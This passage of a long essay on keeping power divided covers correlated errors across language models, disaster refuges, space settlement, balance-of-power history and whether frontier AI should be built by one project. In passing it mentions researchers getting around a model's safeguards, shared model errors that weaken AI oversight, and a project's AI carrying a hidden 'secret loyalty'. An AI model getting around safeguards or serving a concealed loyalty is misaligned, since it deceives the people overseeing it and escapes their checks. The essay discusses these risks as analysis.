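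In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank candidates using its own interviewers or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to a firm. Interviewers rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors, the average value of a firm's hire is as follows.

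| | Rival uses interviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses interviewers | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and get 123.6 each, when they could have had 124.1 by keeping their interviewers. The loss arises because the firm that hires second always has to take the second choice in the shared ranking, whereas its own interviewers might have preferred someone else who was still available.

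The loss in this example is less than half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on such losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The stronger reasons to worry are rare shared failures and the harm to people whom every firm rejects.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, estimated the second kind of harm by having language models rank real CVs. They simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent received none. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the figure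 doesn't measure unfair rejections, but it does show that applicants have fewer separate chances than there are firms.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also compared more than 350 language models on multiple-choice tests. In one test, each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing randomly among them would agree a third of the time. But when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. In a test with more options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 13 per cent expected by chance.

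Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. If this trend continues, users who all choose the best available models will have less diversity than users who choose worse ones.

Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so agreement on a wrong answer doesn't prove that models share a hidden flaw. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answers. Across 38 models and ten tests, shared errors were still modestly more common than chance, at about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

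Tieman and Markou then looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail separately. They compared the models' ordinary answers and found that differences in meaning predicted almost nothing, while differences in how the text was put together, measured with a file-compression program, predicted more. By the second measure, the excess of shared errors was about half as large in the most different pairs as in the most similar ones. They compare this to ecology, where having several species that do the same job protects an ecosystem only if those species respond differently to a shock.

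Forecasting allows a rough count of independent opinions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, their average is worth

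*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. Adding more models barely helps, because even an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.77 would be worth only 1.3. Copies of a single model do little better than one. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

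People who consult these models could start to make the same errors as the models. Spiro looked for this on the forecasting website Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear sign of it. But the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so they may be less likely than most people to copy an AI.

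Voting among models often disappoints for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing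 the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting corrected errors that only one program in a group made, but it couldn't correct an error that two of the three shared.

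*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among groups of five programs on 224 programming problems. Voting achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, or 24 per cent when one model wrote all five. Using different models helped most, and rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

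All these studies measure wrong answers and faulty code. They show that counting companies is a poor way to judge how many independent safeguards exist, but they don't show that AI systems from different companies would all misuse power in the same situation, or all refuse to.

### Can refuges preserve survivors?

Distance can separate people from both shared causes of failure and failures that spread. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) considers places where a few people could survive a disaster and later rebuild civilisation. Such a refuge has to be isolated from the catastrophe and also able to supply itself.

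Islands meet these conditions only partly. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* notes that islands have no land connection to the rest of the world, but that ships and aircraft can still reach them. A remote island with underground shelters might protect people better than a mainland bunker in some disasters.

Beckstead (2015) argues that new refuges have limited value, partly because many catastrophes would do too little damage for a refuge to matter or too much for it to help. Submarine crews, government shelters and isolated peoples also already provide some of the same protection. If only 5 in 100 catastrophes fell between these extremes of damage, and existing groups would survive half of those, even a perfect new refuge would matter in only 2 or 3 of the 100.

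A refuge doesn't have to be remote. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams found that China and Western Australia both served as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19, even though China has a huge population and many neighbours. Both places restricted travellers but continued to trade, which was possible because the virus spread mainly through people rather than goods such as iron ore. Blocking only the carrier of a harm is far less disruptive than complete isolation, but somebody has to identify the carrier in time.

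### Would settlements in space be refuges or rivals?

A self-sufficient settlement on another planet could survive almost anything that happened on Earth. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would still make humanity less safe, and that people should give up the idea for at least several centuries.

Deudney expects settlements to become rivals with no authority above them. A society that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* reports that he thinks expansion would probably create an "extremely offense dominant" system, in which doing damage is easier than preventing it. Distant settlers might eventually evolve into different species with little sympathy for one another. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* points out that Earth couldn't stop them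 from developing dangerous technology, including AI that turns on people.

He also thinks that settlements could make a world government on Earth more oppressive. With no outside enemies, such a government would need few weapons. Once other worlds could threaten it, it would have a reason to arm itself and control its people. Caplan's argument about totalitarian regimes suggests the opposite, since he thought that foreign examples and foreign armies brought such regimes down. A free settlement on Mars might give people on Earth an example to admire, but also give their rulers an excuse to arm.

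Al Globus, who supports settlement, replies in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that asteroids make poor weapons. An attacker might wait centuries for one to pass near the right target, and would have to steer it precisely for years while astronomers watched. Making an asteroid miss Earth is much easier, because delaying it by a few minutes is enough. Nuclear weapons are smaller, more accurate and easier to hide. Globus also objects that *Dark Skies* never compares futures with and without settlements. He thinks nuclear war or a pandemic could end humanity if everyone lives on Earth, but that humanity could recover if settlers could return.

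Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), a critique of Deudney's book, calls most of his scholarship accurate and careful, but finds little support for the prediction that his policies would turn out better than his opponents'.

Much of this dispute concerns the value of *s*. If two worlds each have a 10 per cent chance of disaster, having both reduces the risk to humanity as long as fewer than half of disasters spread from one to the other. Globus is probably right about pandemics, because millions of kilometres of empty space would stop a virus. The answer is less certain for war, because a second world makes war between worlds possible. With a hundred settlements, the limit on spread falls from half to about 1 per cent, and a few aggressive settlements could make everyone less safe.

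Distance protects least against software failures. Mars is between about 55 million and 401 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. CrowdStrike's faulty update was available for longer than 22 minutes, so it could have reached Mars even at its furthest. A settlement that ran Earth's software and accepted its updates automatically would share Earth's software failures.

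Timing also weakens the case for space settlements as refuges. Globus expects the first settlement to be many decades away, and a young settlement would depend on Earth for spare parts and medicine. Until it could make these itself, a catastrophe on Earth would probably kill the settlers too, though later.

### What separation costs

Connections between regions can spread help as well as harm. Suppose two regions each lose their harvest one year in ten, independently, and either can grow enough for both. If they trade, they go hungry only when both harvests fail, which happens one year in a hundred instead of the one in ten each would face in isolation. Trade is therefore safer unless it brings some equally bad disaster, such as a plague, in more than about 9 per cent of years. The real limit would be lower, because a disaster that strikes both regions at once is worse than a local famine,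 since neither can help the other.

Isolated regions also learn less from one another. A city that hears how another city's water supply became contaminated can check its own pipes before anyone falls ill. But copying makes places more alike. If every city adopts the best known design for a water plant, each will have fewer accidents, but all will share any remaining flaw. Diffusion can therefore narrow a dominant actor's lead while making a common-cause failure more likely.

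People can keep much of this benefit if they share knowledge of dangers but continue to use different equipment, though some of that equipment may be worse. A hospital that chose the second-best AI system for variety would make more mistakes in an ordinary year, putting its own patients at greater risk to protect patients elsewhere.

A refuge avoids most of this expense because only a few people have to live apart. If isolation costs people a fifth of their income, isolating everyone would cost a fifth of the world's income, but isolating one person in a thousand would cost 0.02 per cent of it. Such a refuge might save the species from a plague, but if the danger were a government that nobody could remove, it would do very little for the other 999 in every thousand, who would still live within that government's reach.

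## Can power stay divided when rivals can reach the whole world?

Refuges offer little protection from a government that can reach everywhere, so people who fear such a government have to stop it from forming. In the most hopeful view, rivals will do this without any plan, because states that feel threatened by the strongest state will join forces against it. History only partly supports this view, so several writers have looked for ways to deliberately keep power divided.

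### Do rivals restrain the strongest state?

According to balance-of-power theory, no state dominates all the others for long, because the others see the danger and act. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern defender, called it external balancing when states form an alliance against the leader, and internal balancing when each builds up its own strength, often by copying the leader's weapons and methods. He believed this pattern held in every century.

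Most of the evidence came from Europe, where coalitions defeated both Napoleon and Hitler. But scholars had developed balance-of-power theory to explain Europe, so European history couldn't show that it applied elsewhere. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, therefore looked at other state systems. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) gives longer versions of eight of their case studies, including those on Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China's Warring States.

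The researchers counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might dominate the whole system. A small kingdom that allied with Assyria against the kingdom next door did not qualify, because it was helping Assyria. The researchers also examined how states behaved as well as who won, so failed attempts to balance could still count as partial support for the theory. They classed a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it, even if some neighbours stayed free, as Parthia did beside Rome.

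These cases repeatedly ended in domination. The book also surveys more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) summarises the result by saying that balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common, that most systems moved towards a single dominant power, and that Europe was exceptional in never having one.

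This is strong evidence against a universal tendency towards balance, but it doesn't show that most systems end in a single empire. A dominant state may leave others independent, as China usually left Korea, Vietnam and Japan, which acknowledged its superior rank through tribute and ceremony. According to an Oxford University Press article, dominance lasts only if others accept it as legitimate and the dominant state doesn't overextend itself. The article also claims that China never again split into rival states after 221 BC, but China was divided in many later periods.

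The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed this book and three others in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009). He finds that together they give strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of world politics. A weaker theory might survive. As he explains in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), it would separate what states do from what results, so states might feel pressure to balance without necessarily producing a balance.

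### Why do coalitions against the leader fail?

Stopping a conqueror benefits every threatened state, including those that let others fight. Each state therefore has a reason to wait, but waiting is dangerous if conquest makes the conqueror stronger. Suppose a state with a strength of 10 faces five rivals with a strength of 6 each. It conquers them one at a time and adds half of each one's strength to its own.

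| States conquered | Conqueror's strength | Rivals left | Rivals needed to outmatch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 19 | 2 | Too few remain |

At the start, any two rivals could stop the conqueror, but perhaps none of them is sure yet that this is necessary. After two conquests the danger is obvious, but stopping the conqueror now takes all three survivors, so it can prevent this by buying off just one of them. If holding down each occupied country instead used up 1 unit of the conqueror's strength, it would have only 8 units after two conquests, and any two rivals could still defeat it.

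Longer reach can move a system from the second case to the first, because it makes territory easier to hold as well as to seize. Kaufman and colleagues take this argument from the political scientist Robert Gilpin. Better administration has a similar effect, because a state that can tax a distant province gains money and soldiers from conquering it.

China's Warring States show how a conqueror can keep its enemies apart. Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compares China between 656 and 221 BC with Europe between 1495 and 1815. Both had frequent wars and shifting alliances among independent states, but only in China did one state end up ruling all the others. Hui argues that theorists have studied the forces that check domination but neglected the strategies that overcome them, such as bribery, deception and dividing an alliance before attacking it.

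The historian Sima Qian tells of one such deception. In 313 BC an envoy from Qin offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is a few hundred metres) if he would break his alliance with Qi. The king did so, and the envoy then said he had promised only six *li*. Chu attacked Qin in anger, without its ally, and lost.

Hui also points to reforms inside the state. A government that builds a national army, collects its own taxes and appoints officials on merit can fight longer wars and hold more of what it wins. An ambitious state can use such reforms to dominate others, though Waltz thought of them as a defence against domination. Rulers could also raise forces by hiring mercenaries, borrowing from financiers and selling offices, which brought in resources sooner but left the state dependent on the people who supplied them. Successful reforms are hard to copy because nobles or officials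 who would lose by them have good reason to obstruct them.

Outside powers also helped maintain the European balance. The historian Ludwig Dehio observed that new powers from the edges of the system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered Europe's wars against the strongest state at its centre. In a worldwide contest, every state would already belong to the system, so no new power could enter from outside to restore the balance.

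Conquest has also become harder in some respects since the ancient cases. People with a strong national identity resist foreign rule, and Kaufman and colleagues note the argument that the norm of self-determination helped break up Europe's colonial empires. A country with nuclear weapons can make conquest ruinous for the victor. The ancient record is therefore a poor guide to whether one state could now occupy the others, though it is more useful for judging whether frightened states would act together in time.

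### Deudney's union without a ruler

Even if nuclear weapons keep states independent, they leave every state exposed to the others. In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney tries to solve the problems of independence and exposure together. He argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy, in which no authority stands above the rivals, and hierarchy, in which one authority commands them all. As technology advances, people must avoid both over a larger area.

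When armies could barely cross a mountain range, the people on either side could live safely without common rules because neither could do the other much harm. Neighbours within a valley could easily kill one another, so they needed some form of government. Intercontinental missiles put the whole world in the same position as those neighbours. Global anarchy could end in a nuclear war, but a ruler strong enough to prevent one could also kill subjects who had nowhere to flee. Deudney quotes John Locke's remark that a person is worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 men than under the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men.

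States used to grow by conquest, or by uniting against an outsider. In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) argues that both routes to a world state are now blocked. Nuclear weapons make it easier for countries to destroy one another but harder to conquer one another, and the world as a whole has no outside enemy. He instead proposes a "negarchy", a union in which members bind one another and none of them rules.

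One such bond would give an international agency part of the launch codes for every country's nuclear weapons. The agency would release its part only under agreed conditions, so it could block a launch but couldn't order one. Suppose a national leader has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly ordering a launch in a decade, and the agency has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving such an order. If the two errors are independent, the risk of a wrongful launch falls to 0.1 per cent. The benefit would be smaller if the same false alarm could deceive both, and a country might fear that the agency would withhold its codes during a real attack. Deudney also proposes that states keep fewer weapons ready and make them slower to use.

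His model is the early United States. In its abstract, *The Philadelphian system* (1995) describes the American Union between 1787 and 1861 as something between a single state and a group of fully independent ones. The member states kept militias, so the central government had no monopoly on legitimate force, but the states had too little autonomy to act like European countries. Each state had an equal vote in the Senate regardless of size, and Congress shared control over foreign affairs with the president.

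The example gives more reason to hope that people can design such an arrangement than that it will last. The arrangement broke down after 74 years because its members couldn't settle their dispute over slavery, and the civil war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The arrangement also didn't protect enslaved people or the Indigenous nations whose land the Union took. Fear of foreign powers had helped bring the states together, and Deudney himself says that a world union would have no such enemy to unite it.

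### How would the world get there?

Reviewers have criticized Deudney most for not explaining how world government would come about. Inoguchi (2008) admires *Bounding Power* but complains that it doesn't make clear how to get there without the violence and rigid hierarchy that Deudney wants to avoid. He asks how anyone would persuade nuclear states to give up their weapons, and whether the United States would go first. He also objects that Deudney builds his theory from Western thought alone, though similar ideas appear in the political history of many other countries.

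Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, predicts that illiberal nuclear powers would refuse to join a liberal union with powerful arms-control bodies, which he thinks would amount to American rule. His main evidence is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

American officials first drew up a plan for international inspectors and a gradual transfer of atomic materials and knowledge to a United Nations commission. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the Americans still had their bombs, and trust a body staffed largely by Western experts. After the discovery of Soviet atomic spies, President Truman and his advisers decided the plan was too risky for the United States too. The version they submitted to the United Nations, the Baruch Plan, withheld American secrets until full inspection was in place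 and removed the veto over punishing violators. Stalin was certain to reject it. The American military chiefs thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating would be too little.

Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on war-making weapons could reassure everyone. But he accepts that countries won't submit to a world state that one of them dominates, so his remedy faces much the same obstacle as Deudney's.

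Partial restraint has had more success than either. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) describes arms control as an alternative experiment in building world order, in which governments have slowly negotiated and carried out some limits on nuclear weapons. These agreements show that rivals can partly bind one another without a common ruler. Craig replies that the agreements have not produced a powerful supranational body, and that fear of retaliation is still the main restraint. Deudney used to think that the use of a nuclear weapon might shock governments into reform, but by 2016 he was less confident and thought it might start another arms race instead.

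### Making technology spread

Buterin's remedies require less of governments. He blames concentrated power largely on automation and closed technology, so he looks for ways to help those who have fallen behind catch up and to give small groups the advantages of size.

One way to keep power divided is to require leaders to share what they know, which Buterin calls mandating diffusion. Since a small change in the speed of copying can decide whether a lead grows or shrinks, even a modest law might be enough. He suggests, for instance, taxing products according to how closed they are and exempting companies that publish their technology.

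The United States tried a stronger measure in 1956. To settle an antitrust case, the telephone company AT&T agreed to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents, most of them free of charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues later found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation by other firms, but had no detectable effect in telecommunications, where AT&T kept its telephone monopoly. Access to knowledge evidently helps little if the leader still controls the market where a newcomer would use it.

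Such a mandate needs an enforcer stronger than the company it restrains. Regulators of a large market can sometimes influence what a company does beyond their borders. When the European Union required new phones to use a common charging socket, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide. But no authority can compel a superpower to publish its military technology, and a government may exempt a domestic company whose lead it wants to keep. An enforcer strong enough to overcome both obstacles would itself be a new concentration of power.

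Diffusion also spreads dangerous tools. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If Bostrom is right that some future invention could let small groups devastate the world, sharing everything would be reckless. That worry is a large part of the dispute over whether AI developers should release their models.

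A second remedy is to let rivals connect to a dominant product without its owner's permission, which the writer Cory Doctorow calls adversarial interoperability. This makes the product easier to leave, since people could abandon a poor messaging service at once if they could still message their friends from a rival one.

Compaq used a similar approach against IBM in 1982. IBM's personal computers relied on a small built-in program that IBM owned. Compaq's engineers wrote their own version, which behaved the same way without copying the code, so that software for IBM's machines would also run on Compaq's. Other manufacturers followed, and IBM lost control of the market it had created.

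The owner of an online service has more control over compatible products than IBM had over Compaq's computers, which IBM couldn't disable once they were sold. In December 2023 a small company released Beeper Mini, an app that let Android phones exchange messages through Apple's iMessage system. Apple blocked it within days, saying that it was protecting users' security. That reason may have been convenient for Apple, but the concern is real, because an opening that lets in an honest competitor can also let in spammers and thieves. Interoperability without permission may therefore need legal protection to survive, which again requires an enforcer.

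### Sharing the advantages of size

Small groups can also match a large one by cooperating while keeping different aims. Buterin draws on the idea of "plurality", which the economist Glen Weyl and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang have promoted. They hope that better methods of finding agreement will let people work together on a large scale without merging into an organisation with a single leader.

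Taiwan tested such a method in 2015, when taxi drivers and Uber's supporters clashed over how to regulate the company. Participants in an online consultation voted on short statements and could add their own, but couldn't reply to one another, which removed much of the incentive to quarrel. The software, called Polis, grouped people who voted alike and highlighted statements that won support across the groups. The two sides agreed on matters such as passenger insurance, and the government later adopted rules along similar lines.

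It helped that both sides wanted a settlement and that a government was ready to enforce one. Software can help people find common ground, but it can't create any when one side would rather win outright. The kings of Chu and Qi already had a common interest in resisting Qin, but a better offer was enough to separate them.

Buterin's last remedy is to speed up technology that helps people defend themselves, such as vaccines, indoor air cleaning and secure software, and to make it open to everyone. He calls this d/acc, for defensive or decentralised acceleration. It resembles raising the cost of entry, *f*, in Boulding's model. A weak actor that can protect itself cheaply doesn't need a strong protector, and strong actors have less to gain by attacking it.

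Let's Encrypt is a working example. Websites need a digital certificate to prove their identity and encrypt their visitors' data, and owners often had to pay for one. In late 2015 this non-profit began issuing certificates to the public automatically and for free. A village shop can now encrypt its website's traffic as securely as a bank does, without asking a large company for protection. But websites that rely on the same service for defence can also share its weaknesses. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found that one software error had affected about three million of its certificates.

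Defenses may also arrive too late. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first large vaccination campaigns in Western countries began in December. That was very fast for a vaccine, but more than 1.5 million people had already died. Open defensive research can also help attackers, since they can use a program built for defenders to find the same flaws.

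### Ostrom and the water under Los Angeles

Buterin's remedies repeatedly raise the question of who enforces the rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying communities that enforced rules without one central manager. She called their arrangements polycentric, meaning that several decision-making centres, often of different sizes, act with some independence but take account of one another.

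Her doctoral research examined West Basin, near Los Angeles, where cities, companies and farmers all pumped water from the same underground source. By the 1940s they were pumping so much that seawater was seeping in and ruining wells near the coast. Each user got all the benefit of its own pumping but bore only part of the damage, like the fishing fleets in a shared bay.

The users formed an association, gathered evidence about the basin and went to court to settle who could pump how much. Most then negotiated limits among themselves, and a judge confirmed them. No single body ran the whole system. A court-appointed official measured each user's pumping and published the figures, so everyone could see whether the others were complying. A new local district taxed pumping to pay for replacement water, and the county injected fresh water near the coast to keep seawater out.

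The case shows that voluntary restraint can spread beyond a village, but the users had help from a court and state law. When one city, Hawthorne, resisted the agreement, the court could bind it anyway. California law also let residents create the new district and give it the power to tax. No comparable court can bind a nuclear state that rejects an agreement.

In 1999, Ostrom and several colleagues acknowledged other limits when they asked how lessons from local resources might apply to the whole earth. Larger and more culturally varied groups find it harder to agree. Countries can usually refuse to join a treaty, so a few can hold out for special treatment. Change may come too fast for people to learn from experience, and there is only one planet on which to test rules. West Basin's users lost some wells before they learned to manage the water, but this kind of trial and error is useful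 only if someone is able to try again after the first failure.

### What to centralise and what to leave local

Each of these schemes puts something in common hands, except a pure balance of power, which depends on every state acting for itself.

| Scheme | What it centralises | What it leaves to local actors |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Nothing permanent | Everything, including weapons |
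| Deudney's union | Checks on the most destructive weapons | Most other government |
| Craig's world state | All war-making weapons | Whatever the world state permits |
| Mandated diffusion | The power to make leaders share | What to build with the knowledge |
| Interoperability | Legal protection for those who connect | Which products to make and use |
| Cooperation across differences | A shared method for finding agreement | Aims, and whether to take part |
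| d/acc | Some funding and common standards | Each actor's own protection |
| Polycentric governance | Courts and shared measurements | Detailed rules and daily management |

These proposals give the central body different kinds of power, as well as different amounts. Deudney's agency could stop a launch but would have no missiles of its own, so a corrupt director could leave a country undefended but couldn't conquer it. Craig's world state would hold the weapons, and its subjects would have to trust whoever commanded those weapons. A regulator that can demand a company's secrets falls between the two, because it could publish the secrets for everyone or keep them for its own government.

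Local control is safest where the harm stays local or people can repair it, as with most decisions about water, and riskiest where one actor's mistake can reach everyone. Rivals also find it hardest to agree on a common authority in those riskiest cases. Buterin's remedies can begin without such an agreement, since one company can publish its code and one city can clean the air in its schools. Deudney's union offers more protection against nuclear war, but only if the nuclear-armed states consent to it.

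## Should the most advanced AI be built by one project or by many?

Several companies are building the most advanced AI in late 2026, and none is far ahead of the rest. Some people want governments to merge this work into a single project, which could take precautions without losing to a rival. Others fear a single project more than competition between companies, and some of them would let anyone download the best models.

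### The leading developers and their computers

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead, according to the think tank Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Others, such as Meta in the United States and Moonshot in China, are building frontier models. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

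AI developers need huge numbers of specialised chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates how much computing power the five largest American developers used in December 2025. The estimates are in millions of Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
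| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The effective number of developers is about 4.5, based on the best estimates, which is close to the maximum of 5. Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow.

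Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power that manufacturers have sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent most of what they use. Anthropic rents some from SpaceX, a direct rival. Like the hundred towns that bought their chemical from one factory, these developers make their own decisions but rely on suppliers that could cut them off.

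### How far behind are open models?

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, while developers of closed models keep them secret and let customers send requests over the internet.

Open models trail closed ones by several months, but estimates vary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compares the two on general ability and skill at cyberattacks. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, nine with public questions and eight with private ones.

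| What the researchers compared | Source | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cyberattacks, mid-2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Cyberattacks, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

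The gap is probably wider on private tests because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The private figures may therefore be the better guide to real ability. The table shows no clear sign that open models are catching up. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the strongest open model at cyberattacks in mid-2026. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

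### Access is not control

A person has access to a model if they can use it on someone else's terms. Control means deciding what the model does, who may use it and whether it keeps running. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes how Anthropic's customers, who had access but not control, lost the use of two models in June 2026. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's best models. The US Commerce Department then told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model with restricted access. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide for 19 days.

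Customers could switch to another company's model during those 19 days, so competition gave them some protection, but it would not have helped if the government had given every company the same order. A business that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it whatever the government ordered, as long as it had chips to run it on. But it would still have depended on a large developer for a better model, because having the weights doesn't provide the computing power to train one.

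### One western project or several?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated March 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if western governments centralised AGI development. By this they mostly mean the United States merging its projects or shutting down all but the leading one.

Centralising AI development would end the race between western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit could be modest, because regulation could also slow the race and because rivals sometimes push one another towards safety. For example, they may look for faults in one another's systems, or publish safety research to seem more responsible.

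The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might enlarge the United States' lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five developers together used about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, so pooling would have increased it by about as much as eleven months of growth. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

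Centralising would also change how easily spies could steal the weights. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help guarding them, but it would be a more tempting target. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think centralising would do more to keep the weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

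Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. With no western rival, it would have less reason to sell its best systems. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers. A monopoly could move much of that share to its own research without losing customers to a competitor, which would leave the public with weaker AI and the project with stronger AI. Fewer outsiders would also have the skill to detect a secret loyalty in its systems, and the project would probably work more closely with the president.

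A well-designed project could limit these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Davidson and Hadshar reply that a company in a competitive market must sell good products to survive, while a monopoly does so only as long as its rules require it. They ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring those rules.

Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but they call this very uncertain. They think getting a good version of either arrangement rather than a bad one matters much more than the number of projects.

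They also argue that a single project is not inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can divide the revenue and still cover their costs. A government could also keep the leader from pulling too far ahead, for example by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

### Replies to the verdict

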